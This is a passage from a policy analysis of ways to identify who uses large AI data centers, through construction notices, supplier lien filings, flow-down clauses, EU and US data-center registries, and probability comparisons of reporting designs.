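Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* reports that Fermi America described Project Matador, its planned data center campus with its own power plants, as under construction, although satellite images had shown no noticeable building work for months. Cleanview says Fermi could not raise the money to build because it had not signed a tenant.

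A regulator could therefore ask for the tenant's name when a developer takes out its construction loan. The lender will normally have seen the lease, which makes a false answer riskier. This would not work for every project, because tenants had not yet leased the other 27% of new space and a rich developer can build without a loan.

The tenant on the lease will also often be a cloud company instead of a laboratory. Crusoe's tenant at Abilene is Oracle, although OpenAI uses the computers. If the tenant is a hyperscaler, the lender has little reason to care who the tenant's customers are. A lender might look at those customers if the tenant were a young cloud company with weak credit, because the rent would then depend on the laboratory paying for the chips.

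Newer financing arrangements may separate the lease from the power equipment. McGuireWoods, a law firm, finds that investors increasingly finance power infrastructure apart from the real estate. A company that owns only the turbines could borrow against its contract to sell electricity without ever seeing the lease. Developers also sell some projects in advance while keeping the construction risk, so the company managing construction may not be the future landlord. A rule would have to specify which of these companies is responsible for the tenant.

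### Developers with power but no tenant

A growing number of developers secure land and power first and look for a customer afterward. Pascus (2026), in *Rise of the Data Center 'Wildcatters'*, compares them to prospectors who bought land hoping to strike oil. Curt Holcomb of the property firm JLL told Pascus that these developers accounted for half of the large requests for electricity in Texas. This is a broker's estimate, and it's unclear whether he was counting requests or megawatts.

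Bigger investors are also seeking land with power. *Developers chase powered land as next frontier* (Walter-Warner, 2025) reports that Silver Lake and Commonwealth Asset Management launched a $400 million venture in August 2025 to assemble sites with power in the United States, Canada and Britain. That October, Blue Owl's co-chief executive told investors that what mattered was having secured the right land and power two years earlier, according to Fortune.

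Some of these developers also buy equipment. Cloverleaf Infrastructure has spent $300 million on land, agreements with utilities and electrical equipment for future data centers. According to Pascus, Cloverleaf sold a site with 1.3 gigawatts of power for $200 million to Vantage Data Centers, which is to develop it for Oracle and OpenAI. If Cloverleaf had ordered transformers for that site, Cloverleaf, Vantage and Oracle would all have stood between the manufacturer and OpenAI.

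Such a developer can truthfully declare quite a lot, but what it can declare changes as the project moves along.

| Stage | What the developer can truthfully declare |
|---|---|
| It has an option to buy land | The address, and that it may never build anything |
| It has secured power and ordered equipment | The address, the megawatts, the equipment, and that the site is for a data center with no tenant yet |
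| It sells the site | The buyer, which takes over any later declarations |
| The new owner signs a lease | The tenant |
| The tenant rents computing to others | Nothing more, unless the tenant tells it |

If a declaration were due as soon as a developer requested power, many of the declared sites would never be built. Morris Betesh, a broker, told Pascus that some investors place ten bets and expect to get rich if two succeed. An equipment order would be a better trigger because it costs far more than an option on land. Some projects would still fail after ordering equipment, but the authority could discard their declarations if nobody ever reported an installation.

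A developer talking to three hyperscalers still has no tenant, and a rule requiring it to list all three would expose the talks and create at least two false leads. Such talks may start early. Bisnow's *'The Great Gold Rush'* describes landowners who don't want to pay for power studies without a tenant, and tenants who won't commit until they know the site has power.

A developer could also answer "no tenant yet" to hide a tenant, and outsiders can't easily check. Stack, the developer that Blue Owl uses to build and run data centers, declined to discuss with Fortune whether one of its sites had tenants. Quartz reports that local officials often don't even know who is buying the land until someone records the deed. So the answer should be accepted only for a limited time. A developer could be allowed to order equipment without a tenant but have to name one before supplying power to the tenant's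 computers.

Speculation of this kind may already be declining. Holcomb thinks the true wildcatter days are probably over, and another executive told Pascus that hyperscalers are trying to find sites themselves to avoid paying a middleman. If they succeed, more developers will know the user from the start, because they will be the users themselves.

### Construction notices that name the client

Some governments already require builders or their clients to declare whom a project is for, so a rule of this kind can be routine. These declarations are meant to protect workers and make sure that contractors get paid, so they don't include information about computing.

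In Britain, *The Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2015* require the client to notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) before work begins if the project will last more than 30 working days with more than 20 people on site at once, or will take more than 500 person-days. Twenty-five people working for 21 days would pass the second threshold, so any data center with its own 100 MVA transformer would be far above it.

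The notice, on a form called the F10, gives the site's address and a short description of the work. It names the client, the principal designer, the principal contractor, and any other contractors and designers already appointed. The client must declare that it knows its duties, display the notice on site, and update it if necessary. Even secretive projects have a regulator to notify, since notices for nuclear sites and certain defense sites go to the nuclear regulator.

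The F10 has no space for a tenant, but the regulations define a client broadly, as "any person for whom a project is carried out." *Who is the client?* (Tribich, 2020) explains that several parties can fit this description, including overseas companies. Site 12 LLC would be a client if it were building in Britain. The cloud company might also be a client if its lease required it to fit out the building, since Harper Macleod's *Development Leases* describes tenants with building obligations as one way for a project to have two clients. The laboratory would not be a client if it only rented computers after everyone else had finished the work.

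Clients can also agree in writing that only one of them will count as the client for most purposes. This is sensible for safety, because workers need to know who is in charge. But a rule meant to identify users would have to forbid such agreements, because otherwise the cloud company could agree to let Site 12 LLC be the only client.

Florida's notice has more to do with money. American states let unpaid contractors and suppliers file a lien, a claim on the property they helped to improve. The Florida Senate's *Notice of commencement* (2024) requires most owners to file a public notice before work starts, so that contractors and suppliers can see who is involved. The notice names the owner, the contractor and anyone lending money for construction. A tenant that hires the contractor itself must be listed as the owner, with a statement that it only leases the property. If the cloud company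 fitted out its own part of the building in Florida, the notice for that work would name the company.

The lender must file the notice before it pays any construction money to the contractor, which gives the developer a strong reason to complete the form. A similar rule could make lenders wait for a declaration about the tenant before paying the contractor. The notice lapses after a year unless it states a different date, and the owner needs a new notice if it changes contractors.

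A transformer maker that sells to a contractor has no contract with the owner, so it must send the owner a separate notice to protect its right to a lien. Levelset's *Florida Notice of Commencement* gives the deadline as 45 days after starting work and explains that suppliers use the public filing to prepare the notice. A supplier that later files a lien must state when and how it notified the owner, according to Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 713.08*, which also covers materials that a factory makes specially for the project. Other states have their own versions, usually called preliminary notices, and California's is due within 20 days.

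| Notice | Who must give it | Companies it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| British F10 | Client | Client, designers and contractors |
| Florida notice of commencement | Owner, or a tenant that hires the contractor | Owner, contractor and lender |
| Florida notice to owner | Supplier or subcontractor with no contract with the owner | Supplier, owner and whoever ordered the materials |

Lien law therefore gives an American transformer maker a commercial reason to find out who Marlow is buying for. If the maker also sent its notice to an AI regulator, the regulator could connect the factory, the buyer of record and the owner of the site. This would cost little, because many suppliers already prepare such notices.

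The shortage may weaken that incentive. Troutman reports that makers of scarce equipment often get buyers to pay up front, and a supplier that already has its money doesn't need a lien. Relying on these notices would be unwise unless they were compulsory for large equipment.

### Relying on someone else's check

If several companies around one site had to identify the tenant, they would all ask the developer. It would be cheaper for one company to check and the others to rely on the result. Anti-money-laundering law allows this, but countries differ on who is liable if the check is poor.

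Under the American customer identification rule, a bank may rely on another financial institution to check the identity of a customer they share. The reliance must be reasonable, and the other institution must have a federal regulator and be required to run an anti-money-laundering program. It must also sign a contract to certify every year that it is running the program and will do the checks. When the Treasury and the banking agencies issued the rule in 2003, they said that a bank meeting these conditions would not be liable if the other institution failed to do the checks properly.

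Britain's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 also let one regulated firm rely on another's checks, but the firm relying on them remains liable if they fall short. The international standards set by the Financial Action Task Force likewise leave ultimate responsibility with the relying firm.

Under the American approach, a transformer maker could rely on Tolland only if Tolland had a regulator and a duty of its own. It could not rely on an unregulated contractor's word and then blame the contractor. That limit seems sensible, since contractors may be hard to find or penalize after a project finishes. The British approach would give the transformer maker a reason to choose reliable partners, but the maker might respond by repeating every check itself, which would defeat the purpose of relying on others.

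Reliance also makes it easier for one mistake to spread. In Huang's example, the police and private parties each have a 50% chance of detecting a wrongdoer, so together they detect 75% if they work independently. But if the supplier and the contractor both copy the developer's answer and the developer lies, the regulator will have three matching false records instead of one. Each company should therefore add something it has seen for itself, such as the supplier's serial numbers or the contractor's rack layout.

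### Ways around a contractor's duty

The easiest way for an owner to avoid a contractor's questions is to manage construction itself, which a hyperscaler can do, as can a developer that employs engineers and hires electricians directly. Under British safety law, a client with more than one contractor must appoint one of them as principal contractor, and if it doesn't, it must carry out the principal contractor's duties itself. An AI rule could similarly require the owner to report when it has no principal contractor, but that report would lack the independent view that makes contractors attractive as reporters.

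Having several prime contractors on one site presents a different problem. Marlow knows the substation, Tolland knows the building, and another firm may install the turbines. Andrew Tuch, whose work Hirst (2010) introduced in *Multiple Gatekeepers*, argues that gatekeepers on the same deal affect one another's ability to deter fraud. Huang cites his concern that they may also rely on each other to make the effort. Britain's principal contractor role would partly solve this problem too, since one firm could file the report for the whole site. The others would still need a small duty to speak up if they saw something that contradicted the report, or they would have no reason to look.

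Small firms may object that they can't afford a compliance department. An electrical contractor with 20 employees shouldn't have to investigate a tenant's shareholders, but it could report the address, the client and the equipment it connected, which are all in its paperwork. A reporting threshold of around 10 megawatts would exempt most of its jobs. The threshold should apply to the total for the site, because a developer could otherwise avoid it by dividing a 12-megawatt installation among three contractors at 4 megawatts each.

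Large contractors could make things worse for small ones. Huang points out that competing gatekeepers may adopt strict, visible checks partly to send suspicious customers elsewhere, so everyone spends more without stopping much wrongdoing. Some gatekeepers may refuse whole groups of customers, as banks have done by leaving Caribbean countries. Contractors that feared a large penalty might refuse all new developers, even though most would be honest. A duty to report facts, with penalties only for false or missing reports, would give contractors less reason to refuse them.

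State-owned builders would be as hard to trust under an international agreement as state-owned utilities, since a government could order them to file false reports. A foreign turbine or transformer maker might be the only company involved that the government didn't control, which is a good reason to leave suppliers with some of the duty.

The most serious objection, at least within one country, is that contractors depend on their clients. A builder that reports a hyperscaler may lose the current job and every job after it. Accountants have the same conflict of interest, and Huang describes how scholars blamed it for gatekeepers' failure to stop the fraud at Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001. One proposal was to base an accounting firm's penalties on its annual revenue, so that failing in its duty would cost more than losing a client.

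Regulators often make one company police another. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, finds that American firms must write into their contracts a right to inspect third parties, and must pressure or punish those that break the rules. But Van Loo mainly describes large companies that can make their partners comply. A contractor would be policing the company that pays it, and would have little power to insist on inspecting a hyperscaler's computers.

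The duty placed on employers to enforce immigration law is a discouraging precedent. Kraakman used penalties for hiring people without permission to work as one of his examples, and Congress adopted them in the year his article appeared. *Private Monitoring of Gatekeepers* describes the effort to make employers enforce immigration law as a chronic failure. It proposes giving other people, including informants and the wrongdoers themselves, incentives to report gatekeepers that neglect their duties.

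A data center would have plenty of potential informants, since hundreds of people may work on the site and many move to another employer when it is finished. A reward for reporting a false declaration might therefore do more than a larger fine for the contractor. Requiring every contractor to file the same form for every large site would also help. A hyperscaler could then hardly punish Tolland for filing, because any replacement would have to file too.

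## Would a chain of end-use statements work?

Tolland's report would cover only what Tolland had learned on the job. A more ambitious rule would require every company involved in the site to sign a statement about whom it is buying for and pass it back toward the manufacturer. Exporters already use similar statements to keep weapons and sensitive goods away from forbidden users.

### Certificates and clauses that follow the goods

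An end-user certificate is a declaration of who will receive exported goods and what they are for. It is best known from the arms trade, where an exporting government usually wants one before it licenses a sale. It typically lists the goods and quantities, names the army or company that will use them, and includes a promise not to pass them on without permission. The user signs it, often with its own government's endorsement, so the exporter doesn't have to rely on a broker's word.

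A certificate is only as reliable as its signature and any later checks. Arms brokers have used forged certificates and bought genuine ones from corrupt officials. Even an accurate certificate describes only what the user intends when signing it, and that may change.

An arms exporter at least knows what kind of user to look for. A certificate for power equipment would have to identify who will decide what the computers do. Otherwise, the utility could truthfully sign it as the transformer's end user.

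A flow-down clause is a contract term that each buyer must repeat in its own contract with the next party. The manufacturer puts the term in its contract with Marlow, Marlow puts it in its contract with Site 12 LLC, and Site 12 LLC puts it in the lease. The cloud company that signs the lease must then follow the manufacturer's term, even though the two have never dealt with each other.

The European Union has tried something similar on a large scale. After Russia began evading sanctions, for example by falsifying where goods came from, the EU added Article 12g to its main sanctions regulation in December 2023, according to the EU SME Centre's *EU Sanctions Against Russia*. Exporters of aviation goods, jet fuel, firearms and "common high priority items" (mostly electronics and other parts useful for weapons) must now put a "no re-export to Russia" clause in their contracts with buyers outside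 the EU. The European Commission (2024) tells exporters to include adequate remedies for a breach and not to sell to a buyer that refuses the clause.

The Commission's model clause, reproduced in National Law Review's *EUxterritoriality*, requires the buyer not to sell the goods, directly or indirectly, to Russia or for use there, and to use its "best efforts" to keep that ban from failing. This is looser than a strict flow-down clause, which would require the buyer to repeat the ban in its own sales contracts. Doing so would be an obvious way to show best efforts, but the buyer could choose another.

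Clifford Chance's *Guidance published on no re-export to Russia clauses* (2024) explains two other features that anyone drafting a power equipment rule would need to consider. An exporter that learns of a breach must report it to the authorities. Sales to nine partner countries, including the United States, Japan and Britain, are exempt. The exemption saves a lot of paperwork, but a dishonest buyer in an exempt country never has to promise not to re-export to Russia. Exempting established utilities from a transformer rule would leave a similar gap.

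The EU also gave exporters until December 20, 2024, to add the clause to contracts signed before the rule, if they still had goods to deliver. A transformer rule would need a similar deadline. With an average wait of 128 weeks, a rule that covered only new orders would miss nearly two and a half years of deliveries.

There appear to be no published figures on how many buyers have honored the clause. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *No Russia clause* notes that many European exporters already used such clauses as good practice, and that Article 12g is meant to deter buyers by exposing them to contractual penalties. Reed Smith's *Compliance is achievable* describes early worries about the number of contracts to amend, resistance from buyers outside the EU, and whether courts would enforce the clause. The number of contracts containing the clause would not show whether it works, because a smuggler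 can sign one. The volume of goods reaching Russia would also reflect other sanctions, which the EU tightened over the same period.

Transformer makers should have less trouble with reluctant buyers, because a buyer that has waited two years for a factory slot is unlikely to give it up over a contract term. Enforcement would be harder, because the manufacturer has a contract only with Marlow. If the cloud company broke its promise, Site 12 LLC would have to act against its own tenant, and it might prefer to keep collecting the rent.

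The Russian clause also requires much less information than an end-use statement would. A buyer can promise not to sell to Russia without knowing who its final customer will be. Engine No. 1 could have promised never to supply an undeclared AI site, and to demand the same promise from anyone who took over its turbines, but it could not have named Microsoft. A flow-down clause for early orders would therefore work best as a promise to name the tenant by a set date.

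### Reporting on the site instead of the sale

A statement attached to a transformer can go out of date with every resale or change of tenant. Governments can avoid some of this by collecting reports about the data center itself, and both the EU and the United States are building systems to do so. These systems are meant to measure energy use, not to find AI laboratories.

In the EU, the operator of any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power must report to a European database, according to CMS's *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*. That much power can run very roughly 400 to 500 H100s. A reporting scheme can therefore cover sites a twentieth of the size at which orders for power equipment start to look unusual.

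The operator has to name itself and the owner. Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024) lists the other general details as the site's name, contacts, location and type, such as a company's own data center or one that rents out space. Operators also report figures on energy, water, waste heat and renewable power. An official could tell from the type that a site has tenants, but the operator doesn't have to name them.

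Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* explains that operators file through their national government, which passes the information to the Commission, and that the public sees only combined figures. So the EU already has a confidential list of data centers with their owners and operators. Adding the main tenant would take one more line on the form, though lawmakers would probably have to change what officials may use the list for.

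Compliance started poorly. The Commission told operators not to file until their national coordinator had sent them a reference number, and many coordinators were slow to do so. Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, reported that as a result the authorities enforced neither the May nor the September 2024 deadline, except in Germany and the Netherlands, which had their own laws. The Government of Ireland's *Data Centre Energy and Sustainability Performance Reporting Obligations* said that operators had to report even though Ireland was still writing the underlying directive into national law.

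The 2024 round therefore tested the governments more than the operators. Measuring compliance properly also requires an independent list of the sites that should have filed, and equipment records could help build one. If a manufacturer had delivered a 100 MVA transformer to an address missing from the database, an official would know to ask about that site.

The EU may soon give operators a better reason to file. In the spring of 2026, the European Commission asked for comments on a scheme to rate data centers. Under the draft regulation (European Commission, 2026), the database would issue each site's rating as an electronic label. An operator that wanted to show customers a good label would have to be in the database, but one running a hidden laboratory would have no use for a label.

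The United States is further behind. On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Energy Department's statistics agency, proposed a yearly survey of every data center designed for at least 1 megawatt of computing. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that the agency expects about 1,400 filers and plans to start the survey in 2027, after taking comments until January 26. A campus whose buildings share power and cooling would also have to report, according to the Taiwanese news article *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (商傳媒, 2026).

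In its notice, EIA did not list the questions or state whether companies would have to answer. Its administrator had told Senator Elizabeth Warren in an April letter (EIA, 2026) that the agency planned a mandatory survey. The letter also describes the topics of EIA's voluntary pilot surveys, which included electricity use, on-site generation, floor area, servers and cooling. It mentions no question about owners or tenants.

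Even a question about tenants would not help an AI regulator much under the current plan. EIA would publish only totals, and a federal confidentiality law would restrict the answers to statistical uses, so an investigator could not search the forms for a laboratory. This protection probably makes companies more willing to answer honestly, so removing it could damage the survey. A separate form would be safer and need not be expensive. EIA estimates that its whole survey would take each filer about nine hours a year and cost around $830.

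Other American lists are growing too. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed a permitting law that makes certain data centers and cryptocurrency mines pay all the transmission costs assigned to them (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Enacts Law Making Eligible Data Centers Responsible for Assigned Grid Costs*). The law also makes EIA add computing sites to Form 861, a survey that utilities already fill in, 商傳媒 reports. PJM proposed a registry of data centers in July (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*), and 商傳媒 reports that FERC has approved a requirement for utilities to list customers of 50 megawatts or more. Pennsylvania now requires data centers to report their energy use to the state each year (DiGangi, 2026, *Pennsylvania data centers face increased oversight under new law*). A utility filling in any of these lists would most naturally enter the customer it bills,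 as in the connection files in Texas.

### Four designs on one campus

To compare reporting rules, suppose the developer behind Site 12 LLC sets up another project company, Site 13 LLC, to build a 1-gigawatt campus, enough for roughly 750,000 to a million H100s. This time, Marlow designs and builds the campus. The campus needs twelve 100 MVA transformers, including two spares, all from one manufacturer. The names and dates are invented.

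| Month | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Marlow orders eight transformers and the utility orders four for its own substation. The campus has no tenant |
| 18 | A cloud company leases the whole campus |
| 30 | The transformers arrive. Marlow installs its eight, the utility's crew installs the other four, and Marlow soon finishes the job |
| 36 | The cloud company rents most of its chips to an AI laboratory called Ashby |
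| 60 | The cloud company leaves, and another laboratory, Quill, leases the campus and installs its own chips |

Ashby is the main end user of the compute from month 36 to month 60, and Quill takes over that role afterward. A regulator would like to know both names as well as the address.

| Design | Whom it names, and when | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier asks only its buyer | Site 13 LLC at month 0, through Marlow | The cloud company, Ashby and Quill |
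| Statements pass up the chain to the supplier | Site 13 LLC at month 0, the cloud company at month 18, and Ashby at month 36 if Marlow still forwards statements | Quill, and probably Ashby |
| The contractor files at installation | Site 13 LLC and probably the cloud company, at month 30 | Ashby and Quill |
| The site owner files and updates | Site 13 LLC at month 0, the cloud company at month 18 and Quill at month 60 | Ashby |

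Asking only the buyer produces the earliest information at the lowest cost. If Marlow answers honestly, the manufacturer learns the address and size of the campus two and a half years before anyone can switch it on. But it would underestimate the campus's size by a third if the utility said only that its four transformers were for the grid. Nobody has to tell the manufacturer anything after month 0, so its file never includes a tenant.

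In theory, passing statements up the chain is much better than the other designs, because only it could identify Ashby. But Marlow has left by month 36, so Site 13 LLC would have to send Ashby's name to a contractor with no further interest in the campus, and the contractor would have to forward it to a manufacturer that delivered the transformers six months earlier. Quill is a harder case because its only purchase from anyone in the chain was a lease, and by then Site 13 LLC may have no contact at the manufacturer.

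A contractor's filing at installation comes late, but it covers what was actually installed. Marlow can list serial numbers, the electrical layout and the number of racks, and by month 30 it has probably dealt with the cloud company's engineers. If the rule also covers the utility's crew, an official can count all twelve transformers. However, Marlow files only once, before either laboratory arrives.

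Site 13 LLC still owns the site at month 60 and signs every lease, so it can report each new tenant without asking anyone. EIA plans to collect figures for the previous year. If owners reported on that schedule, officials might not hear about a tenant that arrived in January until the following year. They would hear much sooner if the owner had to report within 30 days of signing a lease. If the developer sold the campus, the sale contract would need a flow-down clause requiring the new owner to take over the updates.

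Site 13 LLC misses Ashby because Ashby rents chips from the tenant, which doesn't change the lease. To close that gap, the cloud company would have to report any customer that uses a large share of a site, much as BIS's November rule requires some data centers to look into who rents their chips. The authority would still learn from the owner's report which cloud company to ask.

The owner's filing also lacks independent confirmation, so an official would have to check a report of "no tenant" against other evidence, such as the site's electricity use.

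### Some illustrative arithmetic

Simple probabilities show why long chains are fragile. The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often these companies pass on a name correctly.

Ashby's name has to pass through four links to reach the manufacturer: from Ashby to the cloud company, then to Site 13 LLC, then to Marlow, and then to the manufacturer. If each link independently passes on the true name 90% of the time, the manufacturer gets it about 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If each link works 80% of the time, the figure falls to 41%. For the manufacturer to get the true name 90% of the time, each link would have to work more than 97% of the time.

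The manufacturer would also have to send the name to the authority, which adds a fifth link and lowers the chance that the name arrives from 66% to 59%. Reporting directly to the authority from earlier in the chain would help a good deal. If Site 13 LLC did this, the name would cross three links and arrive 73% of the time. If the cloud company did, the name would cross two links and arrive 81% of the time.

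Alternatively, each company could tell the authority only who its own customer is, and officials could assemble the chain themselves. They would have a complete chain only about as often as before, but they could see which company had failed to report and ask it. A manufacturer with a blank form may not know which company failed to pass the name on.

Several companies reporting separately can do better than one chain. Suppose the utility, the contractor and the developer each reveal the true user half the time, and their failures are independent. All three fail 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so at least one reveals the user 87.5% of the time.

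Confidentiality agreements can undo much of this. A developer that has promised secrecy to its tenant will often make its contractor and utility promise the same, through a kind of flow-down clause. If there is a 30% chance that an agreement stops all three from reporting, the chance of learning who the user is falls to 0.7 × 87.5%, or about 61%. Adding a fourth reporter of the same kind would raise it only to 66%, because the agreement would cover that one too. A law that let companies report to the authority despite any confidentiality agreement could restore the full 87.5%.

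If the utility and the contractor simply copy the developer's answer, the chance falls back to 50%.

False alarms are a separate problem, because nearly all large orders are legitimate. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 orders are for undeclared AI sites, and that a screening rule flags 80% of those 10 and 5% of the other 990. The rule would flag 8 orders correctly and about 50 wrongly.

| | Orders | Flagged |
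|---|---|---|
| For undeclared sites | 10 | 8 |
| For anything else | 990 | 49.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 57.5 |

Only 8 of about 58 flags (14%) are correct. Investigators would open roughly seven cases for each undeclared site they found, and would still miss two of the ten. That workload might be acceptable if each case took a phone call and a look at a satellite image. But a flag would be a poor basis for refusing to ship a transformer, because six out of seven refusals would affect a legitimate buyer.

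An independent check of the flagged orders would help. If officials compared them with electricity records, for example, and this check also flagged 80% of the orders for undeclared sites and 5% of the others, about nine orders would remain, 72% of them for undeclared sites. But officials would find only 6.4 of the ten undeclared sites on average. The benefit would also shrink if one false statement from a developer could make both checks wrong.

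### Secretive companies and hostile states

These probabilities describe companies that forget, guess or keep quiet for commercial reasons. A short form, a deadline and a reminder would help the careless ones, and small improvements at each link make a large difference to the whole chain, as the jump from 41% to 66% shows. Companies that keep quiet need to know that their competitors won't see the answer. They have no strong reason to lie to an authority that keeps the tenant's name confidential, particularly if they face a penalty for lying.

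If a national government wants to hide an AI project and directs the utility, the contractor, the site owner and the laboratory, all four will name whichever user the government chooses. Their failures are then not independent, so multiplying the probabilities no longer makes sense, and adding more domestic reporters doesn't help.

| Design | Careless or secretive companies | A state that directs the whole site |
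|---|---|---|
| The supplier asks only its buyer | The address and usually the owner | The address and the buyer's false answer, if the supplier is foreign |
| Statements pass up the chain | Sometimes the user, often an incomplete chain | A complete and consistent set of false statements |
| The contractor files at installation | The equipment, the owner and usually the first tenant | A false report, unless a foreign firm does some of the work |
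| The site owner files and updates | The current tenant, if someone checks the answers | A false report or none |

The ranking changes between the columns. Against ordinary companies, the owner's filing works best because it stays up to date and depends on the fewest people. Against a hostile state, it is close to worthless. The manufacturer's record, though only an address and a serial number, becomes the most valuable item because a foreign manufacturer doesn't take orders from that government. Flow-down clauses offer little here, because a European exporter could hardly expect a court in that country to enforce a promise against a buyer the government controls.

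A chain of statements has one advantage against a state, which is that more people have to sign, so more people know about any lie and could reveal it. But a state with its own transformer industry, such as China, can keep foreign manufacturers out of the chain. It may still want large gas turbines from abroad, unless it can power the site from its existing grid.

A state would also struggle to hide a 1-gigawatt campus, which satellites can see. It would instead lie about who was using the computers or what for, and a transformer maker can't check either claim. Sites below about 10 megawatts are easier to hide, but their equipment is too ordinary to attract attention. Supplier records would therefore be most useful against a state for sites between these sizes, and only where the state had to import the equipment. The verification papers likewise treat supplier information as a supplement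 to stronger methods.
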